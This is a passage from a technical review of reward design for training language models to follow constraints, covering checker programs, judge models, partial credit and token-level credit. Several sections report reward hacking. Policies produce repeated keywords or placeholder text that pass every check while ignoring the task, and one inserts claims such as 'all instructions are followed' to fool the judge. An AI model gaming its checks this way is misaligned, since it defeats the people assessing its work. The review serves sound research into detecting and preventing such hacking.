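| Full IF-RLVR recipe | 92.2 | 44.6 |

DPO slightly lowered the IFEval score, even though every preferred answer met all its constraints. On IFBench, DPO and GRPO gained only 4 to 5 points, while the full recipe gained 19.

The filtering may explain part of that difference. It removed every prompt on which all five models had failed, so the GRPO run in this comparison didn't include the hardest prompts either. GRPO doesn't need the filter, because a checker can score whatever the policy writes. But the full recipe probably also had two or three times as many prompts and may have trained for longer, which could also account for some of the gap.

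### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

The full recipe's scores are far above those of the finished Tülu 3 model, which had the same starting point and reached 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. The IFBench gains varied by type of constraint. Scores rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on constraints about individual words and from 13.3 to 36.7 on constraints about sentences, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on counting constraints.

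Some constraints in IFBench are similar to those a model trains on in IFTrain. Both lists include a constraint, worded almost identically, that requires a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. IFTrain also requires one palindrome where IFBench requires ten. Both require the model to copy a span of text, though one counts positions in characters and the other in words. Some of the 19-point gain therefore comes from practice on very similar tasks.

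Several smaller experiments tested what a model can carry over from training:

- **Numbers outside the training range.** One constraint limits the number of sentences. A model trained with limits between 20 and 40 and tested with limits between 1 and 20 did worse than one trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as using the test range, and often better.
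- **Missing categories.** Leaving out length constraints or keyword constraints hurt IFEval most. Leaving out constraints on capital letters or on format barely mattered.
- **More familiar types.** Adding IFEval's types to IFTrain's 29 raised the IFEval score, which was highest with all 25 included, but had less effect on IFBench.
- **Rewriting.** In a second version of IFBench, the model receives an earlier answer and has to rewrite it to meet a constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained only on single requests, scored 71.7 on this version and 45.9 on the ordinary one. Training on a mixture of both formats raised the scores to 72.9 and 54.8.

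Models that had only been pretrained before IF-RLVR scored even higher on IFBench. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.1, compared with 44.6 for the Tülu model built on it. But in the runs from pretrained models, the policy also had instructions to reason before answering, a limit of 10,240 tokens, and no penalty for drift. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but Pyatkin and colleagues favour reasoning.

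### Why training on more constraints helped

Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six. IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two, yet training with up to five or six gave better results on both tests than training with up to three. This is puzzling if a policy learns mainly from complete successes, because those are rarer when prompts have more constraints.

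Partial credit is one possible explanation. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of samples. The table gives the chance that a group of 16 contains such differences, assuming that each constraint is satisfied independently of the others.

| How often the policy meets each constraint | One constraint | Five constraints, strict reward | Five constraints, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
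| 44% | nearly 100% | 23% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 56% | 98% | 98% |

If a policy meets each constraint 44% of the time, partial credit makes five-constraint prompts about as informative as single-constraint ones, but under the strict reward most of them provide no training signal. If the policy meets each constraint 95% of the time, five-constraint prompts are more informative than single-constraint ones under either reward. At that rate, all 16 samples satisfy a single constraint 44% of the time, which leaves GRPO nothing to compare, and adding four more constraints makes it more likely that some samples fail. The starting model already scored 81 on IFEval, so it may well have been close to the 95% case on familiar constraint types.

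Longer lists of constraints also give the model more practice. If prompts have one to five constraints and each length is equally common, each sample gets an average of three pass-or-fail results instead of one. Because the lists range from one to $n$ constraints, the training set still contains short ones, on which a weak policy can succeed early.

That mixture may matter a lot. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) normally trained a model in stages, adding constraints at each stage. When the model was trained directly on the long lists of constraints instead, rewards became sparser and it learned less. Ordering prompts by difficulty is a separate method, but this one comparison suggests that long lists help only if the policy can already earn some reward on them.

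*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that partial credit for half-correct answers can also impede learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on two sets of prompts. Every prompt in a set carried the same pair of IFBench constraints. One version of the training gave a reward of 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

Suppose, for example, that one of 16 samples meets both constraints, 12 meet only the easier one, and three meet neither. The strict reward gives the success an advantage of +3.87 and every other sample −0.26. Partial credit gives the success +2.32 and each half-correct answer +0.26, so the 12 half-correct answers together receive a larger total advantage (3.1) than the success. If the half-correct answers resemble one another, the policy may settle on answers that satisfy only the easier constraint.

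The Allen Institute itself later adopted the strict reward. For the language models in *Olmo 3* (2025), its researchers reused the IF-RLVR prompts with up to five constraints but gave a reward of 1 only if an answer met them all. They discarded groups in which every answer earned the same reward and kept sampling until the remaining groups filled each batch. Before reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they also removed prompts that the starting model solved more than 62.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised that model's IFEval score from 75.9 to 88.2 and its IFBench score from 28.3 to 41.6.

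So partial credit isn't necessary for large gains, at least when a team has enough computing power to replace the wasted groups. Generating answers for this model took about 14 times as much computation as updating it, partly because the institute's reasoning models gave answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens. The run also included mathematics, code and general chat, so the gains may not all come from the constraint prompts.

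It is still unclear why longer lists of constraints helped in IF-RLVR, because Pyatkin and colleagues varied the number of constraints only under the summed reward. If the advantage of five or six constraints disappeared under the strict reward, that would be good evidence for the partial-credit explanation.

### Answers that pass every check and ignore the question

A response can pass a program's checks on word counts and keywords and still be useless. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a mathematics problem about a flower shop that wants to find the most profitable discount, with four constraints: use the word "interview" at least five times, write at least 972 words, include four other keywords such as "shoulder" and "physical", and highlight at least six passages. The trained model responded with the five keywords in bold type, repeated over and over. Enough repetition satisfies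 all four constraints, but the response doesn't mention flowers or profit.

IF-RLVR also made the Tülu model worse at ordinary chat. Its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model. Scores for other skills fell much less, from 84.3 to 83.2 in grade-school mathematics and from 68.7 to 66.4 on a broad test of knowledge.

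Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, measured how common such answers become. They trained a model on IFTrain's 29 constraint types with a strict reward, then used a judge model to look for shortcuts, such as very short text or strings of placeholders that pass the checkers with little content. Shortcuts made up 4.5% of responses before training and 40.1% at the end. In a separate audit of end-of-training answers that passed every check, 73.5% relied on a shortcut. These percentages depend on one judge model and a single training run, but they suggest the flower-shop answer is an extreme case of a common problem.

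The strict reward did not protect against this. It requires an answer to meet more constraints, but it uses the same checkers, and text without content can satisfy five checkers as easily as one. Rare successes may even make the problem worse, because if genuine answers seldom meet every constraint and strings of placeholders often do, most of the samples available for reinforcement will be placeholders.

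### A bottleneck in the next stage of training

Wei and colleagues also found that training on constraints can make a model succeed less often on a different task. They sampled repeatedly from the policy on a fixed set of mathematics problems before and after constraint training, and the share of problems on which every sample failed rose from 20.3% to 64.1%. A later round of GRPO on mathematics would get no training signal from those problems.

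When the researchers continued with mathematics training, the share of problems the model never solved fell only to 50.8% after 20 steps. By then, the model always solved another 47.7%. Only 1.6% still had a mix of correct and incorrect samples, which left GRPO with almost no training signal.

The cause seems to be the first few words of an answer. After constraint training, the policy's most likely first word on mathematics problems was "Answer", whereas mathematics training favoured openings that lead into a step-by-step derivation. When the researchers forced the constraint-trained policies to begin with such an opening, both models they tested solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts. The policies therefore still had much of their mathematical ability but rarely sampled the openings that made use of it.

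Training in the other order had a mixed effect on constraints. For Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics training raised average success on IFEval by 6.5 percentage points but reduced the share of prompts solved at least once in 32 attempts by 9.8 points. The average alone does not show that more prompts had become impossible in practice. When constraint training followed, a strong penalty for drift preserved most of the mathematics gains but produced the smallest improvement in constraint-following.

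### Adding a human-preference score

The bonus that Pyatkin and colleagues added to discourage answers like the string of keywords depends on two scores. Let $V$ be the reward from the constraint checkers and $S$ the preference reward model's score for the same answer. The final reward $F$ is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>\alpha\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le\alpha\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

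The threshold $\alpha$ was 7, roughly the reward model's average score. An answer that received a positive reward from the checkers gained a bonus of 1 if its preference score was above $\alpha$ and lost 0.5 otherwise. An answer that met no constraint got no bonus, whatever its preference score.

With weights of 1, the repeated keywords in the flower-shop answer would earn 4 points from the checkers and probably lose 0.5 for quality, leaving 3.5. A proper solution that broke one constraint would score higher, with 3 points plus the bonus, for a total of 4. But a dull answer that makes a real attempt at the task and meets every constraint would also score below a lively answer that breaks one, so training can reward the policy for breaking a constraint when this improves the prose.

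The results show a similar trade-off.

| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint checks and preference score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward recovered about five-sixths of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The preference score may not be the only reason these gains shrank, because this run lasted 1,100 steps and used 8 samples per prompt instead of the usual 16.

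For *Olmo 3*, the institute's researchers used separate prompts for the two goals. Programs scored responses to the constraint prompts, a judge model scored responses to the general chat prompts, and the policy trained on both kinds along with mathematics and code. Training on constraint prompts alone had again raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, while the mixture reached a similar IFEval score without that drop. In the final 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose slightly during reinforcement learning, from 50.6 to 52.1.

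The mixture worked less well for the models that answer without reasoning first. In the 32-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning raised the IFBench score from 36.3 to 39.7 but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 69.7 to 59.8. The mathematics and code in the mixture may have caused some of that drop, since the same run raised the score on one mathematics competition from 23.3 to 57.9.

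## Deciding whether a sample succeeded: VerIF

IF-RLVR checked answers with programs, which can't assess tone or content and gave the full score to an answer made of five repeated keywords. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) keeps programs for hard constraints and adds a judge model for soft ones, so a model can train on a much wider range of requests. But the judge makes mistakes, which do the most damage on prompts where real successes are rare.

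### How VerIF scores an answer

VerIF gives an answer two verdicts. Programs return $c_{\text{hard}}=1$ if the answer meets every hard constraint. The judge reads all the soft constraints at once, reasons in writing, and returns $c_{\text{soft}}=1$ if the answer meets every one. The reward is the average:

$$R=\frac{c_{\text{hard}}+c_{\text{soft}}}{2}$$

The snake-plant answer, with one bullet too many, would get 0 for the hard constraints and 1 for the soft ones, so its reward would be 0.5. A warm, simple answer with 500 words and nine bullets would also get 0.5. VerIF therefore gives partial credit for meeting all the constraints of one type, but none for meeting only some of them. Zhang and colleagues later split the checking between programs and a judge in the same way.

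Peng and colleagues chose this division after a pilot test in which a checker had to pick the better of two answers. When the worse answer broke only hard constraints, programs picked correctly 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 31.5%. When the worse answer broke only soft constraints, programs scored 13.2% and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Scores can fall below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because a tie counts as an error.

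### The VerInstruct data and the training runs

The training set, VerInstruct, starts from about 25,000 existing instruction-answer pairs. A language model reads each answer and writes constraints that the answer already satisfies, such as its style or format, and a script adds length limits based on the answer's actual length. Because the constraints describe an existing answer, VerInstruct should contain few of the impossible prompts that come from combining constraints at random. Another model writes the checking programs. The finished set has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and 77.7% of the constraints are soft.

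Peng and colleagues used GRPO, with 16 samples per prompt, to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and a version of Tülu 3 that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. Before training, each model's solve rate on IFEval was over 20 percentage points higher with 64 attempts per prompt than with one, so both already produced successes that training could reinforce. Training with VerIF raised the reasoning model's IFEval score from 59.9 to 75.6.

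The table shows how the Tülu model's scores changed when the researchers removed or replaced parts of the checker. Multi-IF tests models on conversations in several languages, and the table gives scores for the third turn. CFBench covers hard and soft constraints and uses GPT-4o as the judge.

| Checker used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
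| VerIF (programs and QwQ-32B) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B for every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Programs for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| VerIF with Qwen2.5-72B as a weaker judge | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

Removing the judge hurt scores the most on all three benchmarks and left the CFBench score below its starting value. Removing the programs lowered the IFEval score by 8.3 points but raised the CFBench score by one point.

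Using the weaker judge for soft constraints lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points, even though IFEval contains only hard constraints and the same programs scored those constraints in both runs. Better judging of soft constraints may help a model follow instructions in general, or scores may vary a lot between runs. The researchers used IFEval to choose which checkpoint to keep, so the IFEval scores of all the trained models are probably inflated.

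Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, found much less benefit from soft constraints. They trained each of four models separately on VerInstruct's hard constraints, its soft constraints, and a mixture of the two. Across five benchmarks, the models trained on hard constraints alone averaged within 0.6 points of those trained on the mixture, with two scoring higher and two lower. Training on hard constraints alone also raised CFBench scores by 2 to 5 points, whereas the programs-only run by Peng and colleagues lowered them by 4. A likely reason is that the prompts in Peng and colleagues' run still contained soft constraints, which the policy could ignore without losing reward. Three of the five benchmarks test only hard constraints, which favours training on hard constraints.

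Judging is also slow. With QwQ-32B on eight GPUs, computing rewards took about 180 seconds per batch, roughly 80% of each training step. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter replacement on about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's written verdicts. The smaller model needed one GPU and 120 seconds per batch, and the policy trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

### Why mistakes matter most when successes are rare

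As a hypothetical example, suppose a judge accepts 95% of true successes and 5% of failures. If 2% of 10,000 samples succeed, the judge accepts 190 of the 200 successes and 490 of the 9,800 failures. Only 190 of the 680 rewarded samples, or 28%, are true successes. If 40% of the samples succeed, it accepts 3,800 successes and 300 failures, and 93% of the rewarded samples are true successes.

GRPO magnifies the problem. At a 2% success rate, 72% of groups of 16 samples contain no success. With a perfect checker, these groups would have zero variance, but with the imperfect judge, 56% of them contain at least one accepted failure. If a group contains exactly one, dividing by the standard deviation gives that sample an advantage of +3.87, the same as a single real success would get.

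Random mistakes are less harmful than the 28% suggests, because they partly cancel out. Let $p$ be the true success rate, and let the judge accept a share $t$ of successes and a share $f$ of failures. Suppose its mistakes depend on nothing else about the answer, and leave out the division by the standard deviation. The average update is then

$$t\,p\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{success}]+f\,(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{failure}]=(t-f)\,p\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{success}]$$

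The two sides are equal because, as shown earlier, the contributions of successes and failures to the average of $s$ sum to zero. With $t=0.95$ and $f=0.05$, the average update points in the right direction at 90% of its full size, whatever the success rate. But when successes are rare, any single update is far noisier. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same quantity, $t-f$, and reports programming experiments with artificial noise in which learning broke down when $t-f$ reached zero, as predicted.

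A judge's mistakes don't cancel out if the policy can learn to cause them. If a judge accepts any failed answer that opens with a confident summary, training makes such openings more common, which raises the judge's error rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors and concludes that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one experiment it describes, randomly reversing the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions lowered a model's final score only from 75.9 to 72.0. In another, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

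Models can exploit errors in programs too, as the shortcuts learned from IFTrain's constraints showed. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that IF-RLVR raised constraint satisfaction most, and lowered answer quality most, on constraints about individual words, where the starting models struggled most. This fits the earlier suggestion that rare successes encourage shortcuts. In *LIFT* (2026), the median answer from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on IFTrain's constraints shrank from 114 words to 18 in 390 steps.

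### How often judge models are wrong

Judges' measured error rates depend heavily on the test. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) had models write one answer that met a constraint and another that deliberately broke it. Four judges accepted 0.7% to 1.7% of the violations and rejected 9% to 15% of the compliant answers. However, deliberate violations are easy to spot, and *SEQUOR* had already removed constraints that judges often disagreed on.

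Zeng and colleagues ran a harder test that is much closer to VerIF. They compared the judges' verdicts with human experts' labels for a model's ordinary answers to VerInstruct prompts. When QwQ-32B judged all the soft constraints at once, as it does in VerIF, it caught only 33% of the failing answers. When it judged each constraint separately, it caught 57.5%. Programs did better on hard constraints but still missed 19% of the answers the experts had failed.

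The table shows the earlier calculation with these rates. Zeng and colleagues don't report what share of true successes QwQ-32B accepted, so the last two rows assume 95%.

| Judge | Accepts successes | Accepts failures | Rewarded samples that are real, at 2% success | At 40% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B, deliberate violations | 88% | 0.7% | 72% | 99% |
| Illustration | 95% | 5% | 28% | 93% |
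| QwQ-32B, one constraint at a time | 95% (assumed) | 42.5% | 4% | 60% |
| QwQ-32B, all soft constraints at once | 95% (assumed) | 67% | 3% | 49% |

Even in the last row, $t-f$ is about 0.28, so the average update would still favour real successes if the judge's mistakes were random. That may be how VerIF improved its models with such a lenient judge. But there are signs that policies exploit the leniency. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on soft constraints earned about 4% more reward than one trained on hard constraints, yet scored about 2% lower on tests.

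High overall accuracy can hide this weakness. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 constraints as met, partly met or broken. Judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 77% to 86% of the labels. But 85% of the constraints were met, so a judge that always answered "met" would have done about as well as the best of them. The judges were weakest on partly met constraints, which most judges usually labeled as fully met.

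Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) scored judges in *RubricEval* by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so a judge that marks every criterion as met scores 50%. They kept only cases on which several judges had initially disagreed. QwQ-32B scored 80% on the easier cases. On the harder cases, GPT-4o scored 56% and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 85%. Checking one criterion at a time raised GPT-4.1's score from 70% to 82% on a mixed sample, but required a separate call for every criterion.

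### A checker trained on human verdicts

The researchers at Meta and two universities who built the *AdvancedIF* benchmark also tried to make the judge more accurate in their training method, Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL). Writing criteria by hand for the whole training set would have been impractical, so they used thousands of expert-written rubrics to train a model that writes criteria for new prompts.

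They then trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as a checker. They first taught it to imitate human verdicts and the written reasons for them on about 5,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for agreeing with experts on about 14,000 more. Its agreement with people, measured by F1 score (1 is perfect), rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723.

In early runs the policy learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which caused the checker to accept bad answers. The researchers then added two criteria to every prompt: the answer must be free of odd additions such as lengthy self-evaluation, and it must be complete and not cut off. They report that the trained checker was harder to fool and that the extra criteria solved the problem, but they give only examples as support, not the rate of hacking before and after.

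With a strict reward and o3-mini as the judge, RIFL raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF from 51.4 to 58.1. Partial credit reached 53.6. The researchers suggest that partial credit may let more of the checker's errors into the reward. On multi-turn conversations, however, partial credit scored 64.4, compared with 56.4 for the strict reward.

### Where human judgement still enters

VerIF doesn't need a human to label each answer, but people still decided which constraints a program could check, and Peng and colleagues reviewed the generated programs for errors. RIFL uses far more human work, because experts wrote the training prompts, the example criteria and the verdicts used to train the checker.

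Checkers are also measured against human judgments, and people don't always agree. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), two experts agreed at 0.94 on whether answers met soft constraints, while a GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with them at 0.82. Pan and colleagues used models to label most of their test cases, and those labels matched human decisions on 85% of a sample of 160. Some of a judge's measured error on such a test therefore comes from errors in the labels.

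Better judging can't make up for criteria that leave out what people want. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a strong judge scored answers against a rubric during training. When other judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

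## Giving credit for partly successful answers: Rubrics to Tokens

Partial credit can let GRPO learn when no answer meets every constraint, but a single score per answer doesn't show which constraints the answer met or which words met them. *Rubrics to Tokens*, from April 2026, tries to supply this information by linking the judgment on each constraint to particular tokens.

### Two different answers with the same reward

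Suppose one answer to the houseplant request has 45 words and three bullets but is curt and full of botanical terms. Another is warm and easy to understand but has 85 words and five bullets. Each meets a different two of the four constraints, so each gets a partial-credit reward of 0.5. If the other two samples in the group meet one constraint each, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO then reinforces every token of the first two answers equally, including the botanical terms and the two extra bullets.

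Zhang and colleagues warn that this reward ambiguity could lead a policy to neglect some constraints, because a lower-scoring answer may meet a constraint that a higher-scoring one breaks.

Over many samples, the problem is milder than the example suggests. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update under partial credit is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{partial}}]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla P(c_i=1)$$

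Each constraint's success rate has its own term. If botanical terms are as common in long answers as in short ones, the word limit's pushes on them cancel out, leaving the penalty for confusing a beginner. This ambiguity mainly adds noise, so the policy needs more samples to learn the same thing.

Averaging the constraint scores doesn't help when constraints compete. Suppose a policy can write in a cautious style that always meets three of the four constraints, or an ambitious style that meets all four half the time and only one otherwise. With partial credit, the cautious style earns a higher average reward (0.75 against 0.625), although it never meets all four constraints. The strict reward averages 0 for the cautious style and 0.5 for the ambitious one.

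Recent training recipes use different rewards. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses the strict reward, while *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses partial credit for about 900 tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each. The number of criteria may explain the use of partial credit. A policy that meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently, would meet all of them 35% of the time with 10 criteria but only 1.5% of the time with 40.

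### From a verdict to individual tokens

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Alibaba and other institutions developed *Rubrics to Tokens*. They first trained a discriminator, a small language model that takes one constraint and one answer and scores each token in the answer from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the constraint.

Its training data had to include failures as well as successes. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to break a chosen constraint in a good answer with the smallest possible edit. They also removed one constraint from each of a set of prompts and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer them. A language model then marked the passages relevant to each constraint, which produced 62,714 training examples.

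During reinforcement learning, the policy writes a group of answers and the checkers judge each constraint as usual. The method then calculates a token-level advantage in three steps:

1. For each constraint, it gives token $t$ a reward of $s\,p_t$, where $p_t$ is the token's relevance and $s$ is +1 if the answer meets the constraint and −1 if it fails.
2. It subtracts the mean of these rewards over the answer's tokens and divides by their standard deviation.
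3. It averages the results over all the constraints to get $A^{\text{token}}_t$.

The final advantage adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage, which can come from either the strict or the partial-credit reward:

$$A_t=A^{\text{answer}}+0.5\,A^{\text{token}}_t$$

For example, the five-token answer "Snake plants are very hardy" meets a constraint to include the word "hardy" but breaks a second constraint to avoid the word "very". Suppose that, for each constraint, the discriminator gives 0.9 to the word the constraint names and 0.1 to the other four. For the first constraint, the token rewards have a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so "hardy" gets (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.32 = +2.0 and each other token gets −0.5. For the second constraint, the signs are reversed, so "very" gets −2.0 and each other token gets +0.5.

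| Token | Include "hardy" (met) | Avoid "very" (broken) | Average | Final advantage if all eight answers fail | Final advantage if one other answer succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |
| plants | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |
| are | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |
| very | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.25 | −0.625 | −1.00 |
| hardy | +2.0 | +0.5 | +1.25 | +0.625 | +0.25 |

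The last two columns assume the strict reward and a group of eight answers. When all eight fail, the token-level term remains because it compares tokens within one answer rather than comparing answers with each other. When one other answer succeeds, this answer's GRPO advantage is −0.38, but the update still pushes up the probability of "hardy".

The researchers also tried pooling the tokens of all the answers in a group before normalising. Longer answers then had more influence on the mean and standard deviation, and scores were lower in 20 of 21 comparisons.

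### Constraints with no particular tokens

The example works well because each constraint concerns a single word. The annotation rules treat length limits, counts, tone and overall format as global, so every token counts as relevant. No token is relevant when a required word is missing or the answer avoids a forbidden word. In all these cases every token has the same relevance, so subtracting the mean leaves zero for every token. All four houseplant constraints are global, so even a perfect discriminator would add no token-level signal for them.

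A real discriminator's scores are never exactly equal, though. If they vary between 0.98 and 0.99, dividing by the standard deviation makes these tiny differences look meaningful. The published formula has no safeguard against this, and GRPO has the same weakness with nearly tied preference scores.

The token-level term also keeps acting after the policy has learned a constraint. If all eight answers contain "hardy", the policy has nothing left to learn about including it, but the update still makes the word more likely. This may partly explain why the policy's token choices became more predictable during training than they did with ordinary partial credit. "Rubrics to Tokens" interprets the same trend as a sign of more precise rewards.

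### Results on three models

The researchers trained three models on HIR-16K, Zhang and colleagues' set of about 17,000 prompts, each with at least five constraints. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each model met every constraint.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B, IFEval | Qwen3-4B, IFBench | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | Llama 3.2 3B, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
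| No training | 83.4 | 31.0 | 69.7 | 25.9 | 70.6 | 21.8 |
| Partial credit | 84.3 | 32.3 | 78.6 | 28.2 | 68.2 | 23.8 |
| Strict | 83.0 | 33.0 | 79.7 | 32.0 | 76.2 | 24.2 |
| Partial credit and token-level term | 85.0 | 34.0 | 81.2 | 32.3 | 74.5 | 25.5 |
| Strict and token-level term | 85.2 | 34.7 | 82.3 | 32.3 | 79.5 | 26.2 |

The token-level term helped in every case, but some of the gains were very small. With the strict reward, Qwen3-4B improved from 33.0 to 34.7 on IFBench, which is five more prompts out of 294. The paper says its scores are averages over five answers per prompt, but every IFBench score in the table corresponds to a whole number of prompts. This would be very unlikely if the scores were averages of five, so the table probably shows one answer per prompt.

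Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, trained the same two Qwen models on part of the same data, with five runs per method, which gives a sense of how much scores vary by chance. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 to 1.3 points on IFEval and 1.0 to 2.6 points on IFBench. Given this variation, gains of 2 to 3 points from the token-level term are fairly convincing on IFEval but could be chance on IFBench.

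In an ablation on Qwen3-4B, replacing the discriminator's scores with random numbers lowered the IFEval score to 70.4, 13 points below the untrained model. The MulDimIF score was 61.8, compared with 74.3 for the strict reward alone. A token-level term that credits the wrong tokens is therefore worse than none, at least on these two benchmarks. On IFBench, the run with random scores matched the strict reward to two decimal places on both measures, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

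Running the discriminator added 8.5% to the GPU time for reinforcement learning. That figure doesn't include training the discriminator or annotating its data.

### Two papers that disagree about partial credit

The Llama results conflict with an earlier comparison by Zhang and colleagues. They tested both rewards on the same model, as baselines for a method called Hindsight instruction Replay, and found that partial credit worked slightly better.

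| Llama 3.2 3B on IFEval | Zhang and colleagues | *Rubrics to Tokens* |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 70.6 |
| Strict reward | 77.6 | 76.2 |
| Partial credit | 79.1 | 68.2 |

The two papers' starting scores and strict-reward scores nearly agree, but their partial-credit scores differ by 11 points. Both papers used the same training data (HIR-16K), group size (eight) and learning rate. The sampling temperatures in testing differed slightly, 0.6 and 0.7, but that should have affected all three rows.

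The training algorithms differed more. Zhang and colleagues adapted REINFORCE++, which scales advantages over the batch instead of the group, and probably used it for their baselines too. They included a very weak drift penalty and made five passes through the data. *Rubrics to Tokens* used GRPO and trained for 500 steps, or about two passes through the data if each batch held 64 prompts. Its published objective has no drift penalty. The two teams also used different versions of DeepSeek-V3 to judge soft constraints.

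The training curves in *Rubrics to Tokens* show that the Llama run with partial credit became unstable. Accuracy on the training prompts dropped sharply, while the policy's outputs became more random and drifted rapidly from the starting model. The run's score of 68.2 is therefore weak evidence of how partial credit compares with the strict reward when both train normally.

The paper attributes the instability to reward ambiguity because the run with the token-level term stayed stable. But Zhang and colleagues' run had the same ambiguity and used the same data, and its score rose by 8 points. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues also trained this model using GRPO with partial credit, and raised its IFEval score from 46.8 to 58.5. Their drift penalty was 100 times as strong as Zhang and colleagues'. Their training set was also different and much smaller, so their run may have ended before any instability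 could develop.

The missing drift penalty can't be the whole explanation either. Zhai and colleagues trained the two Qwen models using GRPO with partial credit and no drift penalty, and both improved over 300 steps. They used only constraints that programs can check, so errors by the judge model remain a possible cause of the Llama failure, as does a combination of causes, such as judge errors magnified by the scaling within groups.

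Aside from the unstable run, the two papers still differ on which reward scores higher, but the gaps are small. Partial credit scored higher in 17 of Zhang and colleagues' 21 comparisons across three models and seven benchmarks, never by more than 2.8 points. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, the strict reward scored higher in six of the eight comparisons on the Qwen models, by at most 3.7 points. Neither paper reports how much scores vary between training runs, so these results don't establish that one reward is better. Repeating both rewards on the Llama model with several random seeds, with and without a drift penalty, would be a much better test.

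The strict reward's larger lead in *AdvancedIF* was measured on a model that already met every criterion on about half the test prompts. A shortage of successes was probably not that model's main problem, so partial credit had less to offer. On the benchmark's complex-instruction category, partial credit lowered the score from 60.7 to 49.8, while the strict reward raised it to 66.4. The researchers also tested an equal mixture of the two rewards and reported an overall score of 55.7, between the scores for each reward alone. But the mixture's three category scores average 52.8, which would put it below partial credit's 53.6.

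### Finding the tokens without a discriminator

A policy's own predictions can also show which tokens a constraint affects. In *CoRT*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) feed an answer back through the policy twice, once with the criteria in the prompt and once without them. Tokens whose probability changes a lot receive a larger share of the answer's advantage. The reported average gain over ordinary GRPO is 4.4 percentage points.

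Zhai and colleagues extended this idea in October 2026 by removing one constraint at a time. Their method, MRTPO, handles a single constraint as follows:

1. It standardises the constraint's pass-or-fail verdicts within the group to get an advantage $A_k$ for each answer. In a group of eight, meeting a constraint that the other seven answers fail earns about +2.5, while meeting one that only one other answer fails earns about +0.35.
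2. It runs the answer through the policy with the full prompt, then again with constraint $k$ deleted.
3. At each position, it measures the distance $q_t$ between the two predicted distributions for the next token. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap.
4. It multiplies $A_k$ by a weight for each token, where $\bar q$ is the average distance over the answer:

$$w_t=0.5+0.5\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

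The method then adds up the weighted advantages for all the constraints. The first step alone reduces reward ambiguity, because two answers that meet different constraints usually no longer receive the same total.

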